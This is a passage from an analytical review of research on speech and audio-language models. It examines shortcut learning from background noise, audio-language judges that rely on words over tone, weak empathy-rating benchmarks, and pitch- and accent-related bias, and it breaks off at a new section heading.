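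The non-speech classifier for TORGO did slightly better than the one given the whole recording. Jouaiti and Ma also tried two sets of conventional acoustic features, making 15 comparisons between non-speech and whole recordings. Before noise reduction, the non-speech classifier matched or beat the other in eight of them, all on TORGO, UCLASS or DAIC. It never did so on either Parkinson's collection. For NeuroVoz, this may be because the published protocol was to record everyone in the same conditions with the same equipment.

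The evidence is strongest for TORGO and UCLASS. Noise reduction lowered their non-speech scores with all three kinds of features, while the whole-recording scores mostly stayed the same or rose, so much of the information about the label was probably in the background noise. TORGO has only 15 speakers, though, so a 20% test set contains only about three of them. In *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) independently found that most leading methods for detecting dysarthria did as well on the non-speech parts of TORGO and another collection, UA-Speech, as on the speech, or considerably better. *Evaluating pretrained speech embedding systems for dysarthria detection across heterogenous datasets* (2025) attributes this to systematic differences in how the healthy and impaired groups were recorded. The UCLASS result is less surprising because the classifier's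 only task was to recognise the recording site, but it shows that the method can detect such differences when they exist.

The evidence for depression is much weaker than the score of 0.74 suggests. Only 66 of the 275 people in the DAIC collection had depression, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. Classifiers using one of the conventional feature sets scored 0.66 on the first second, 0.67 on the non-speech parts and 0.66 on the whole interview, about the same as that program. The scores for the first second and the whole interview are also identical to two decimal places in five of the six versions of the experiment, which is odd. The classifiers may have been giving nearly the same answers regardless of the input, or there may be a mistake in the processing.

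### What a silence test can prove

If a classifier can predict a diagnosis from silence in new speakers' recordings, the collection contains a cue to the diagnosis outside the detected speech. That cue isn't necessarily spurious. The "silence" may include breaths or weak speech that the software missed, and both could be real signs of illness, as could the length of the pauses.

The test also doesn't show that a model trained on whole recordings uses the cue. The classifier trained only on silence had nothing else to learn from, but one trained on whole recordings might ignore the background because the speech is more informative. Jouaiti and Ma also trained classifiers on the first second and tested them on whole recordings. Scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so what the classifiers learned from the first second was still useful for the rest. In TORGO, 85% of the first seconds contain no speech,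 which suggests that the classifiers learned from the recording conditions. In NeuroVoz, only 10% lack speech, so a good score there could come from the voice. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that their study doesn't identify the cues or show that the cues explain all of the classifiers' performance.

*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's body language. The study used the Pitt corpus, in which patients and healthy people describe a picture to an interviewer. A wav2vec2 model trained and tested only on the silent parts of the recordings was 98.9% accurate. Liu and colleagues joined these parts and used the first 35 seconds, so that the length of the pauses wouldn't give away the answer. The same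 method was 57.3% accurate on a Mandarin collection, so silence doesn't generally reveal Alzheimer's.

They also trained a model only on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It correctly classified 83.1% of the participants in the Pitt recordings and 64.1% of those in the Mandarin collection. Interviewers may talk differently to people with dementia, but that difference would have to be far larger in the Pitt recordings to explain the gap. This result is more convincing than a high score on silence, because the model had learned from speech and was still using something else in the recording.

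Finally, Liu and colleagues reduced the noise and evened out the volume. On the Pitt corpus, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 63.1% for silence and from 97.2% to 82% for whole recordings. Accuracy barely changed on the Mandarin data, which suggests the processing hadn't damaged the useful parts of the speech. About 15 points of the original accuracy on whole Pitt recordings therefore came from features of the recording that the processing removed.

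Equalising loudness doesn't always remove the spurious cues. Loudness was the most important kind of feature in Jouaiti and Ma's analysis of TORGO, but the non-speech score was still 0.92 after they equalised it.

The same test needs care with emotion models. Chen, Hirschberg and Tsao (2023), in *Noise robust speech emotion recognition with signal-to-noise ratio adapting speech enhancement*, argue that users could lose trust in a system that finds emotions in pure background noise, and they designed theirs to avoid this. But a model that must output one of seven emotions will output one for any input. Its outputs for silent clips are evidence of a shortcut only if they match the labels of the recordings the silence came from more often than chance.

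### Finding shortcuts without guessing them first

A silence test finds only the kind of cue that the researcher thought to look for. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, developed a method in September that starts from the classifier's own decisions:

1. Divide a clip into slices of 100 milliseconds, blank out different combinations of slices, and record how the classifier's output changes.
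2. Train a second model to predict those changes from which slices were missing. This gives each slice an importance score.
3. Keep the most important 10% of the clip and silence the rest.
4. Ask six audio-language models to describe what remains.
5. Have a language model look through the descriptions of 30 clips from each class and pick out sounds that recur in one class but not in the others. Keep a sound only if at least three of the six audio-language models support it.

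A person then checks the list. If "laughter" turns up as a reason for detecting applause, the classifier has probably learned a shortcut.

Bolaños and colleagues tested this on everyday sounds, not emotional speech. They paired five target sounds with sounds that often accompany them. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target clips that always included the accompanying sound and another on target clips that never did. They tested the first classifier on target clips with and without the accompanying sound. The scores are balanced accuracy, so 0.5 is chance.

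| Target and accompanying sound | With | Without | Recurring sounds found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter, applause |
| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

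In the first four pairs, the classifier performed significantly worse without the accompanying sound, and Bolaños and colleagues take this to mean that it had learned the shortcut. The method clearly named three of the four sounds. It described wind only as "continuous sound", so a person would have to listen to the clips to identify it.

The wind shortcut may also have been weaker than the 18-point drop suggests. The classifier trained without wind scored 0.85 on the windy clips and 0.76 on the others, so the windy clips were apparently easier to recognise for some other reason. That could account for about half of the drop.

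The method will probably have more trouble with a speaker's average pitch or the noise of a room than with laughter. Blanking out the right slices of a clip removes laughter, because it starts and stops, but leaves much of a low voice or a humming fan, which is present throughout. The method also depends on what the audio-language models can detect and describe. They described some applause as an "explosion" and reported a "beep" where the method had cut off background music.

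The dog and clock pair is a useful control because the classifier didn't appear to learn the accidental association, even though every dog clip in its training data also contained a clock. It did just as well without the clock (p = 0.433), and the method listed no clock sounds among the classifier's reasons. Barking may have been easier to learn than ticking. The test sets had only about 50 dog clips each, so a small effect of the clock could have gone unnoticed.

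## Audio-language models asked to judge a speaker's tone

An audio-language model processes the words and the voice together. When asked about a speaker's tone, it may rely on the words and neglect the sound, which is the opposite mistake from a classifier that relies on room acoustics. Such a model would give a high empathy score to a kind sentence said coldly. An ordinary test might not expose the problem, because kind words are usually said in a kind voice.

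### How far the words alone can go

Combei (2025), in *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, compared emotion recognition from words alone with recognition from sound alone. Both systems sorted short clips into seven emotions. The clips came from MELD, a dataset drawn from the television series *Friends*, and the labels came from a majority vote of five annotators. In the word-only system, software transcribed each clip and a text network turned the transcript into an embedding. In the sound-only system, a large wav2vec 2.0 network produced an embedding from the recording. Combei kept both networks fixed and trained the same kind of small classifier on each network's embeddings.

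The word-only system had a weighted F1 score of 51.5% and the sound-only system 49.3%. With transcripts made by people, the word-only system scored 60.9%, so transcription errors lowered its score by about nine points.

The 2.2-point gap is too small to show that words are generally the better source, and it doesn't cleanly compare words with tone. A wav2vec 2.0 embedding represents the sounds that make up the words, so the sound-only classifier could have learned from the words too, much as Atmaja and Sasou's model learned the sound of particular Japanese sentences. A classifier that used tone alone may therefore score below 49.3%.

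### When words are a shortcut

A model can legitimately use the words on MELD, because the labels describe how a character feels and what the character says is good evidence of that. As Combei notes, the word-only method wouldn't work on RAVDESS because its actors say the same sentences for every emotion.

Whether words are legitimate evidence depends on what the score is for. A helpline trying to tell if a caller is in distress should use anything the caller says. But if a company wants to know whether its agents sound warm while reading from a script, the words don't help, because every agent says the same ones.

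Ordinary speech is a poor test of whether a model can judge tone, because a speaker's words usually match their tone. Suppose a test has two possible tones and the words match the tone in 90% of the clips. A model that judges by the words alone will score 90%, but it will be wrong about every clip in the other 10%. Those include the sarcastic "thank you" and the tearful "I'm fine", where judging the tone requires using the voice.

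### Same words, different voice

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, August 2026) reports a counterfactual test of this problem in audio-language models that judge voice assistants. A judge hears a user speak, hears two possible replies and picks the better one. Developers use such judges to compare assistants, and sometimes as reward models.

Each item in the test has one sentence spoken with two different emotions, and a fitting reply for each. For example, a user says that a meeting has moved to tomorrow, once angrily and once sadly. Neither reply names the emotion it suits. Both versions of the sentence use the same words, so a judge that relies on the words cannot tell which reply is right.

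Miller and colleagues took 189 emotionally ambiguous sentences from the CAVA collection. They paired anger with sadness, surprise with sadness, surprise with neutral speech, and anger with surprise. Text-to-speech software produced the voices, and a language model wrote the replies.

The test has two formats. In the one-recording format, which is how people normally use a judge, the judge hears one version of the sentence and chooses between the two replies. In the two-recording format, it hears both versions and matches each to a different reply. Chance is 50% in both formats because each has two possible answers. The "tone" columns in the table give the results when the prompt also told the judge to focus only on tone of voice and not on words.

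| Judge | One recording | One recording, tone | Two recordings | Two recordings, tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 55.2% | 65.3% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 52.1% | 60.1% | 80.6% | 86.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 52.4% | 58.7% | 79.4% | 83.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 53.1% | 59.0% | 74.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 53.8% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3% | 55.4% | 45.3% | 54.9% |
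| Voxtral-Small | 52.9% | 53.2% | 53.9% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 50.0% | 47.1% | 51.7% | 54.1% |

Three other judges scored between 46% and 60%. With one recording and no instruction about tone, only Gemini-3-Pro had a 95% confidence interval that excluded chance, and only just (50.1% to 60.1%). All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Five human annotators, told to focus on tone, each judged 50 single recordings and scored between 62% and 100%. The lowest scores came from non-native English speakers. Gemini-3-Pro's comparable score was 65.3%, slightly above the lowest human score. The human sample is too small to show how well a typical listener would do.

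### Why a second recording helps so much

Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy rises by 29 points when it hears both versions. Part of the rise is simply due to having more evidence. If a judge's errors on the two recordings are independent and follow a bell curve, then

accuracy with two recordings = Φ(√2 × d), where accuracy with one recording = Φ(d)

Here d is the strength of the evidence in one recording relative to the random error, and Φ converts it to a probability. An accuracy of 55.2% means d is about 0.13, which predicts 57% accuracy with two recordings. The actual accuracy was 84.3%, so the extra evidence explains very little of the gain.

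A better explanation is that the judge scores one reply higher than the others regardless of the recording. In this invented example, a judge rates how well each reply fits each recording on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Reply written for anger | Reply written for sadness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angry recording | 6 | 7 |
| Sad recording | 4 | 8 |

When the judge gets one recording at a time, it picks the reply for sadness both times and is right half the time. When it gets both recordings, it compares the two possible ways of matching them to the replies and chooses correctly, because the correct matching totals 14 and the wrong one totals 11. The judge's scores do reflect the difference between the recordings, but its general preference for one reply outweighs that difference unless the format cancels it out.

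Miller and colleagues checked the paired replies and consider them equally good. The replies in each pair had similar sound quality, but when a language model rated their wording on a five-point scale, the median difference within a pair was one point for relevance and one point for naturalness. That seems large enough to make a judge prefer one reply whichever recording it hears. Counting how often each judge picks the same reply for both recordings would test this explanation.

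The two-recording format may also help by showing the model that the test is about voice, since only the voice differs when both recordings contain the same words. Miller and colleagues favour this explanation, and the higher scores after the instruction about tone support it. Either way, the one-recording result is what matters in practice, because a real user speaks only once.

### Hearing the emotion without using it

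A judge that picks the wrong reply may have misheard the emotion or may not know which reply suits it. Miller and colleagues separated these possibilities with three probes:

- **Perception:** the model hears the recording and chooses between the names of the two emotions.
- **Response mapping:** the model reads the transcript and the correct emotion, then chooses a reply. There is no sound.
- **Final judgement:** the model hears the recording and chooses a reply, as in the one-recording format.

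In another, staged version of the test, the model first names the emotion, then chooses a reply based on the transcript and the emotion it named. The table gives accuracy when the model is told to focus on tone.

| Judge | Perception | Response mapping | Final judgement | Staged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 76.5% | 96.6% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.0% | 94.3% | 60.1% | 78.4% |
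| Gemini-3-Flash | 77.2% | 96.6% | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.3% | 80.7% | 47.9% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 92.6% | 53.8% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.7% | 96.0% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

All six models usually chose a reply that suited the emotion when its name was given in text. The two GPT models failed mostly because they couldn't identify the emotion from the audio. The Gemini models identified it much more often, but didn't reliably use it to choose a reply.

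Miller and colleagues use the term "Potemkin failure" for cases where a model passes an item's perception and response-mapping probes but still picks the wrong reply. This happened on 26% of items for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 19% for Gemini-3-Pro.

Lucky guesses probably inflate those figures, because a model that can't detect the emotion will still pass the perception probe half the time. If Gemini-3-Pro detected the emotion in 53% of recordings and guessed on the rest, it would pass the probe 76.5% of the time, which matches its actual score, and 23.5 of those points would come from lucky guesses. If it also guessed the reply for the recordings it got right by luck, about 11% of all items would be wrongly counted as Potemkin failures. The same calculation for Gemini-2.5-Pro attributes 8 or 9 of its 26 points to luck, which leaves a substantial share that luck can't explain.

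The staged results are better evidence that the Gemini models don't use information they detect in the audio. Gemini-2.5-Pro's score rose 18 points just from writing down the emotion before choosing. Some of that gain may come from the question, which narrows the possibilities to two emotions. A model judging tone in ordinary use would have to name the emotion without that help.

The failure is worse on some sets of recordings than on others. In an earlier version of the test that used whole conversations, Gemini-3-Pro picked the right reply 67.6% of the time without an instruction about tone and 77.6% with one. It did almost as well when it heard only the user's last turn.

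### When the mood changes during a conversation

Miller and colleagues then adapted 500 conversations between a user and an assistant, averaging about ten turns, so that the user's mood changes at one of two points and the right reply depends on which. In one example, a cheerful user asks for a cheap seafood restaurant and the assistant can't find one. The user either sounds frazzled from then on or stays cheerful until the assistant gives a vague answer about whether a guesthouse has clean bathrooms. Both versions use the same words, and the right reply apologises for whichever failure came just before the change.

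When given one conversation at a time, every judge scored between 47% and 55%, even when the prompt explained that the user's tone would change. Five human annotators given the same explanation scored between 88% and 92%. The gap between people and models is much clearer here than on the single sentences.

But the gap isn't mainly due to errors in recognizing emotion from speech. With the explanation, Gemini-3-Pro identified the user's emotion correctly in 88.9% of turns. When it was given the correct emotion in writing for every turn, it chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time. So part of the difficulty is working out what upset the user, which would also be a problem in a written conversation.

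Hearing both versions raised Gemini-3-Flash to 79.4%, but only with the explanation. Without it, the score was 53.6%.

### Real and synthetic voices

Text-to-speech software lets a researcher change the emotion while keeping the words the same, but a model might respond differently to real people. Miller and colleagues replaced CAVA's recordings of human actors with synthetic voices because the actors often failed to make the emotion clear.

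They later ran the single-sentence test on the actors' recordings as a check. For each model, they compared how often each combination of passed and failed probes occurred with real and with synthetic speech. The patterns were very similar, with a rank correlation above 0.9 for every model.

This result is reassuring, but the test is fairly weak, because a model that can't detect emotion in either kind of voice will show the same pattern for both. Several of the eleven models would therefore have passed whatever the voices were like. The result is more informative for the Gemini models, which can detect emotion in synthetic speech.

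Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *EchoMind*, found that the three best models they tested had more trouble with real voices than synthetic ones. They wrote 1,137 short lines whose words don't reveal the speaker's state, and mostly used synthetic voices to say them in different ways, such as sadly, in a whisper or with a cough. One man and one woman then recorded 491 of the lines. On the human recordings, the models were worse at recognising what was in the voice, reasoning about it and, most of all, replying to it. Because only two people recorded the lines, their particular voices could partly explain the difference.

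Synthetic voices can also introduce a shortcut into the test. For the longer conversations, Miller and colleagues generated several versions of each turn and kept the one that scored best on automatic checks. An emotion recogniser did much of the checking, but for "frazzled" speech the software looked for a fast, high-pitched voice. A judge that treated any fast, high voice as frazzled would do well on those recordings but might misjudge someone who naturally speaks that way. The audit can show that a judge responds to the voice, but not whether it relies on the right vocal cues.

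### Models as judges of spoken empathy

*AEQ-Bench* asked audio-language models to rate how supportive a spoken reply sounds, which is closer to scoring empathy. Five models replied aloud to recordings of people speaking, and each recording came with a short written context. Human annotators and four audio-language models then rated the delivery as good, fair or poor, taking into account tone, pace and pauses.

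GPT-4o's judgements of delivery were consistent with people's in 88.7% of comparisons, slightly more than the 86.5% for two people. The measure of consistency is very lenient, though. It compares how two raters score a pair of replies, and counts them as consistent in any of these cases:

- both prefer the same reply
- both give the two replies equal scores
- one gives equal scores and the other sees a difference of no more than one step

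Two people who chose their scores at random would count as consistent 63% of the time under this rule. Each would be equally likely to prefer the first reply, prefer the second or tie, and a difference of exactly one step has a probability of 4/9. The total is 2/9 + 1/9 + 8/27. Qwen2-Audio, the weakest judge, reached 66.3%.

A judge could do well by giving nearly everything the same score, and GPT-4o came close to doing so. On a scale where 1 is good and 3 is poor, its average ratings for the five models ranged from 1.71 to 2.02, while people's averages ranged from 1.13 to 2.32.

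When *AEQ-Bench* switched to a five-point scale, consistency fell to 43%. Random scores would be 49% consistent if the same rule applied, but the paper doesn't specify the rule for the five-point scale.

The model judges also disagreed with people about which voices were best. The table gives average ratings (lower is better) for replies to one set of recordings, in which actors say the same sentences in different tones.

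| Model that replied | Supportive content, rated by Qwen2.5-Omni | Delivery, rated by GPT-4o | Delivery, rated by Qwen3-Omni | Delivery, rated by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.05 | 1.88 | 1.07 | 1.28 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 1.13 | 1.95 | 1.28 | 2.32 |
| Baichuan-Omni | 1.25 | 1.99 | 1.48 | 1.95 |

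People thought the two Qwen models sounded much more supportive than GPT-4o, but both model judges ranked GPT-4o first. Self-preference alone doesn't explain this, because one of the judges, Qwen3-Omni, rated GPT-4o above itself.

The judges' ranking for delivery matches the ranking for how supportive the content was, as one would expect if they were rating the words instead of the voice. This doesn't prove they were, since the same models could be good at both delivery and content, and the test didn't hold the words fixed. Another reason to suspect it is that *AEQ-Bench* also tried to have models rate the emotion in the replies, but dropped the measure partly because the GPT and Qwen judges relied mainly on the text.

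Describing the voice in words first helped the Gemini models in the audit, but it didn't reliably help here. *AEQ-Bench* had Qwen3-Omni write a description of each voice for the judge. The descriptions were too flattering, often describing a flat machine voice as calm and empathetic, and the judge's ratings agreed less with people's. Asking for objective descriptions brought the ratings closer to people's but made them too harsh. Choosing between two named emotions is much easier than describing a voice from scratch.

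Zhou and colleagues found a similar disagreement. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro rate from 1 to 5 how well the voice of each reply suited the user's vocal style and emotional state, and called this rating the vocal empathy score. Three people rated a sample of the replies on the same scale.

| Model that replied | Rated by Gemini-2.5-Pro | Rated by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step-Audio | 3.35 | 4.15 |
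| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.34 | 2.49 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.27 | 3.73 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro scored the three systems almost the same for vocal empathy, whereas people rated GPT-4o-Audio far below the other two. The human raters said its replies were long and formally structured, and that its voice was more formal than the others, which were softer and warmer. Zhou and colleagues describe the human and automatic rankings as consistent overall, but they clearly differ on vocal empathy.

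Gemini-2.5-Pro is also one of the judges in the August audit, where it picked the right reply to a single recording 52% to 62% of the time, depending on the prompt. This is a good reason not to rely on small differences between the vocal empathy scores, though it doesn't invalidate them, because matching a reply to an emotion is a different task from rating a voice.

When Zhou and colleagues told the three models in writing what was in the user's voice, the models' vocal empathy scores rose by 0.5 to 1.1 points. This agrees with the staged results in the audit, where models also responded better to a description of the voice than to the voice itself. But this finding is also limited because the same judge gave the scores and no human ratings confirm the improvement.

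### High-pitched and low-pitched speakers

Zhou and colleagues also report that models did better with high-pitched recordings than with low-pitched ones in recognition, reasoning and conversation. The speaker's gender made a negligible difference.

The scores measure how well a model understood and answered the user, so they don't show that the models judged high-pitched speakers to be more empathetic.

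The comparison between high-pitched and low-pitched recordings doesn't show that pitch caused the improvement. Zhou and colleagues deliberately varied 39 properties of the recordings, including emotion, age, volume and speed, but not pitch. The recordings in the two groups just happened to differ in pitch, and they probably differ in other ways too. Children have higher voices than adults, and people raise their pitch when they shout or get excited. A model might do better with such recordings because the cue is more obvious.

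The gender result makes this more likely, because the models should have done better with women if high pitch alone helped them. Settling the question would require a counterfactual test of pitch itself.

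## Accent and pitch effects in audio-language models

In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (March 2026), Holtermann, Bui and colleagues lowered the pitch of high voices step by step and checked whether audio-language models described the speakers differently. The models did, although the software that altered the recordings also affected the answers.

### Warm or cold, lawyer or legal assistant

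Eight models, all current in November 2025, received one recording at a time and chose which of two terms better described the speaker. Each pair had a stereotypically female term and a stereotypically male one. Twelve pairs were adjectives, such as "warm" and "cold" or "emotional" and "logical", and twelve were jobs, such as "legal assistant" and "lawyer". With 1,370 recordings and three wordings of each question, each model answered 49,320 questions about adjectives and as many about jobs.

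For every recording of a man, there was one of a woman saying the same words, with a similar accent, age and clip length. The speech was everyday material unrelated to anyone's job or character. About 30% of the voices were synthetic.

Holtermann and colleagues measured stereotyping with a log odds ratio:

LOR = ln[(women given female terms × men given male terms) / (women given male terms × men given female terms)]

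A value of 0 means the speaker's gender made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest values, 0.63 for jobs and 0.34 for adjectives. If a model picked female and male terms equally often overall, a value of 0.63 would mean it gave the female-associated job to about 58% of women and 42% of men. Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.37 and 0.16) and Qwen2-Audio (0.32 and 0.21) also stereotyped clearly. GPT-4o Audio and MERaLiON-1 stereotyped only slightly, and Voxtral, Llama-Omni and MERaLiON-2 showed no significant stereotyping.

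Names sometimes had more effect than voices. When the models read a transcript labelled with a man's or woman's first name, the value for jobs was only 0.23 for Gemini Pro but 0.40 for GPT-4o Audio, whose value for voices was 0.09. GPT-4o Audio also refused to say whether a speaker was male or female, and the safeguard behind that refusal may have weakened its response to voices.

Whether these choices are errors depends on what the model is asked. A model that must guess a stranger's job will be right more often if it takes gender into account, because most legal assistants in the United States are women. But gender is not evidence of how well a particular person does the job or how warmly they spoke in a recording.

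### Why sorting voices by pitch isn't enough

Holtermann and colleagues then sorted the recordings by pitch into eight groups of equal size. The lowest group ran from 84 to 104 Hz and the highest from 208 to 515 Hz. For each group, they calculated the share of a model's choices that were female-associated terms. All eight models had a higher share for the highest group than for the lowest. Gemini Pro had the largest gap, for jobs, with 68.2% in the highest group and 49.9% in the lowest.

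Pitch may not be the cause of this correlation. The lowest voices were presumably almost all men's and the highest almost all women's, so the groups also differed in formants and other features that distinguish men's voices from women's. Men's recordings were matched with women's, but this doesn't ensure that the pitch groups match, so the lowest and highest groups may also contain different sentences and accents.

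Voxtral, Llama-Omni and MERaLiON-2, the three models without significant gender stereotyping, chose female-associated adjectives about equally often for women and men. But they chose them about 4 points more often for the highest-pitched group than for the lowest. Something other than the speaker's gender must contribute to that gap, possibly the sentences spoken.

### Lowering the highest voices

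To test pitch more directly, Holtermann and colleagues lowered the highest-pitched group from its median F0 of 219 Hz towards the lowest group's median of 99 Hz. They used 16 equal steps for the open models and four for the commercial ones, and repeated the adjective questions at each step. They didn't repeat the questions about jobs.

The speaker, words and room stayed the same at every pitch level, so they can't explain a change in the answers. As the pitch fell, the share of female-associated adjectives fell gradually in all eight models. This gradual fall is stronger evidence of a pitch effect than a single before-and-after difference, because an unrelated glitch would be unlikely to grow in step with the pitch change.

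The researchers noticed that pyrubberband, the program they used to shift pitch, itself altered the share of female-associated terms in the answers, even when the shift was too small for a listener to notice. They therefore ran the lowest and highest voices through the program with a negligible shift and used these processed versions as the baseline.

The table gives the percentage of female-associated adjectives. The third column appears to be the processed baseline for the lowest voices, and the last column uses the step closest to that baseline.

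| Model | Lowest voices | Highest voices | Lowest voices, processed | Highest voices, lowered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Pro | 46.7 | 61.2 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Gemini Flash | 25.2 | 33.1 | 34.2 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 39.0 | 46.5 | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| MERaLiON-1 | 33.6 | 39.9 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| MERaLiON-2 | 32.0 | 36.4 | 31.4 | 31.9 |
| Voxtral | 50.5 | 54.6 | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| Llama-Omni | 66.4 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 67.0 |
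| Qwen2-Audio | 66.4 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 71.2 |

For Gemini Flash, processing alone seems to have raised the share for low voices by 9 points, more than the original gap between high and low voices. Comparing the lowered voices (32.8%) with the unprocessed originals (33.1%) would suggest that pitch made almost no difference. For Qwen2-Audio, the same comparison would suggest that lowering a voice makes it seem more feminine.

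Holtermann and colleagues report that processing preserved the gap between the highest and lowest voices. If so, Gemini Flash's share for the processed high voices would have started at about 42%, and lowering their pitch would have reduced it by about 9 points. The same calculation gives a fall of about 14 points for Gemini Pro and 4 for Qwen2-Audio.

The last two columns match closely partly because the comparison uses the best-matching pitch step for each model. If a model's share falls steadily past the target, one of the steps is bound to land near it. The best match came, on average, after 81% of the full reduction, so many of the models had probably overshot by the time the pitch reached 99 Hz. Choosing the best step also partly explains why no model's lowered voices differed significantly from naturally low ones, but the gradual fall in share doesn't depend on that choice.

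### What changed besides pitch

The processing lowered every frequency in the recording, not only F0. Lowering F0 from 219 Hz to 99 Hz, more than an octave, also moves a formant at 500 Hz to about 226 Hz. Men's formants are usually only 10% to 20% lower than women's, so the result would sound like an implausibly large speaker. Holtermann and colleagues acknowledge that the changes are unnatural and suggest this may be why the best match came before the full reduction.

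The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of F0 from that of the formants. Lowering both cut Gemini Pro's share from 61% to about 47%. If the two effects add up, F0 could have accounted for 3 points of that drop and the formants for 11, or F0 for 11 and the formants for 3. Repeating the experiment with software that holds the formants in place would show which split is closer to the truth.

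The correction for artefacts is also incomplete. A negligible pitch shift shows how the program alters any recording it processes, but a large shift may add further distortion. Raising the pitch of the lowest voices would be a good check, because it should also distort the recordings but, if pitch is the cause, move the answers in the opposite direction.

That check matters most for Voxtral, Llama-Omni and MERaLiON-2. If a higher voice alone made these models choose female-associated adjectives, they should have chosen them more often for women, who generally had higher voices. They didn't, so distortion could explain why their answers changed. Distortion is less likely to fully explain the results for Gemini Pro, which responded to both the natural difference between men's and women's voices and the artificial one.

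Pitch may also affect a model's responses by changing which gender the model assigns to the speaker. As the voices became lower, the models labelled fewer of them female. Gemini Pro, which stereotyped the most, identified the speaker's gender correctly 99% of the time, compared with 53.5% for Voxtral and 36% for Llama-Omni. It is plausible that recognising gender leads to stereotyping, but there are too few models here to establish that. If it does, a woman with a low voice whom the model still identifies as female might be stereotyped in the same way as any other woman.

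### From adjectives to empathy

These results support the claim that some audio-language models use pitch, or frequencies that change with it, to describe a speaker, but they don't show that any model uses pitch to score empathy. The adjective pair closest to empathy was "warm" or "cold", followed perhaps by "gentle" or "forceful" and "tactful" or "direct". But the published shares combine all twelve pairs, including "weak" or "strong" and "submissive" or "dominant". Calculating the effect for "warm" or "cold" alone would need no new recordings.

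If that pair follows the overall pattern, models would rate higher voices as warmer. Research on human listeners mostly finds the opposite, that lower pitch sounds more caring, at least when it is low relative to the speaker's usual voice. A model could therefore give a counsellor a lower score for dropping their pitch, which people tend to find comforting.

Another reason for caution is that this experiment varied pitch over a range of 120 Hz, whereas the cancer clinicians McHenry and colleagues recorded lowered their pitch by only about 10 Hz when giving bad news. If the effect were proportional, a 10 Hz change would shift Gemini Pro's share by only about one point.

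Other evidence suggests that gender effects depend heavily on the task. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found that nine models were relatively robust to the speaker's gender but very sensitive to the language and the order of the answer options. Option order could explain why some models in the March experiment preferred female-associated terms for everyone, but not why their preference changed with pitch. In *VoiceBBQ* (2025), Qwen2-Audio's answers barely changed with gender or accent, while LLaMA-Omni's changed significantly. Holtermann and colleagues found the reverse for gender, using different questions and a later version of LLaMA-Omni. Finding no effect of a vocal feature on one task is therefore poor evidence that the same model will show none on another.

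### The same script in five accents

An experiment at the University of Washington is closer to how a company would score speech, because its models gave ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-Audio 1.5 and Qwen 3 Omni scored identical scripts from 1 to 7 for delivery and for content. The scripts covered job interviews, conference presentations and spoken English tests, and were spoken in American, British, Chinese, Indian and Nigerian accents. The models generally rated the American and British accents highest, the Indian accent in the middle, and the Chinese and Nigerian accents lowest.

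Ranking accents by average score doesn't show how much the accent mattered. Averages of 5.9 and 5.8 give the same order as averages of 6 and 3, but only the second gap would change many decisions. The spread between speakers with the same accent also matters, since a gap of 0.3 points between accents is easy to overlook if individual speakers differ by 2.

Having every speaker read the same script rules out differences in wording, but people with different accents can also differ in pitch, speed, fluency and the microphones they use. The cleanest comparison would use speakers who can say the same sentence convincingly in two accents. Otherwise, a study needs enough speakers of each accent for individual quirks to average out.

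Accent effects do recur with different sets of human speakers. *VIBE* (2026) tested how models' open-ended answers changed with the speaker's accent, using two collections of recordings with different sentences and first languages. Models that were more affected by accent in one collection also tended to be more affected in the other (rank correlation 0.76). In the second collection, which had only 24 speakers, the average bias score was 8.25 for giving advice but 1.97 for reviewing candidates. The low score for reviewing candidates is compatible with the Washington ranking, because a consistent difference in scores can be small. The gap between the two scores suggests that how a model behaves when giving advice is a poor guide to how it will assess people.

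Whether a study finds an accent effect can also depend on how it compares replies. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used cloned voices to say the same words in six accents, then measured how helpful the models' replies were. When a judge scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, accent had no significant overall effect, and many replies got a 3. When the judge compared replies to two accents directly, replies to the Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of the time and lost to those for every other accent. The judge rated the two replies equally respectful in 88% of comparisons, so the models seem to have been as polite to speakers with this accent as to others, but less helpful.

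Direct comparisons detect differences that a coarse scale hides, but a win rate doesn't measure their size, so one accent could lose every comparison by a trivial margin. An empathy product that scores one call at a time is more like the separate ratings, but if a manager ranks staff by those scores, small differences again determine who comes out ahead.

### When a low score for delivery is an error

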